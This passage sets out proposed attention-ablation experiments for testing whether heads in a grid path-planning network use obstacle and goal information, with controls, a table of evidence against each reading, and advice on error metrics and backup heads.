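To test an obstacle-attending head, the researchers would remove its attention to all obstacles and rescale the rest. As a control, they would remove the same amount of attention from free cells at similar distances. If the plan depends on the head's information about walls, the network should underestimate the length of detours. In the 5 by 5 grid, the prediction for the second cell in the top row should fall from 11 towards 3, the cell's distance without walls. Errors tend to be larger far from the goal, so a fair test would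 compare cells with and without detours at the same action distance, both near and far from the goal.

To test whether a head tracks nearby obstacles, researchers could remove its attention to obstacles within three moves of the query cell, and separately remove an equal amount of attention to more distant ones. Doing this for one query cell at a time would show the local effect. If they did it for all cells at once, later layers could spread an error from cells beside a wall to cells far from it.

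| Reading | Evidence against the attention pattern | Evidence against its use in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A head attends to the goal | Attention doesn't follow the goal to new positions | The shift stays near 0 when the head's output comes from the donor map |
| A head attends to obstacles | Obstacles receive no more attention than the position baseline predicts | Removal does no more harm than the control, or harms cells with and without detours equally |
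| A head attends to nearby obstacles to get accurate distances | Obstacles receive no more attention than free cells at the same distance | Removing attention to nearby obstacles does no more harm than removing attention to distant ones |

The researchers should record both the squared error and the share of correct moves, because adding 3 to every distance in a perfect prediction raises the squared error from 0 to 9 without changing any move. If changing one head has no effect, they should also repeat the test by changing all the heads with the same attention pattern together, because a backup head could hide the effect of changing just one.
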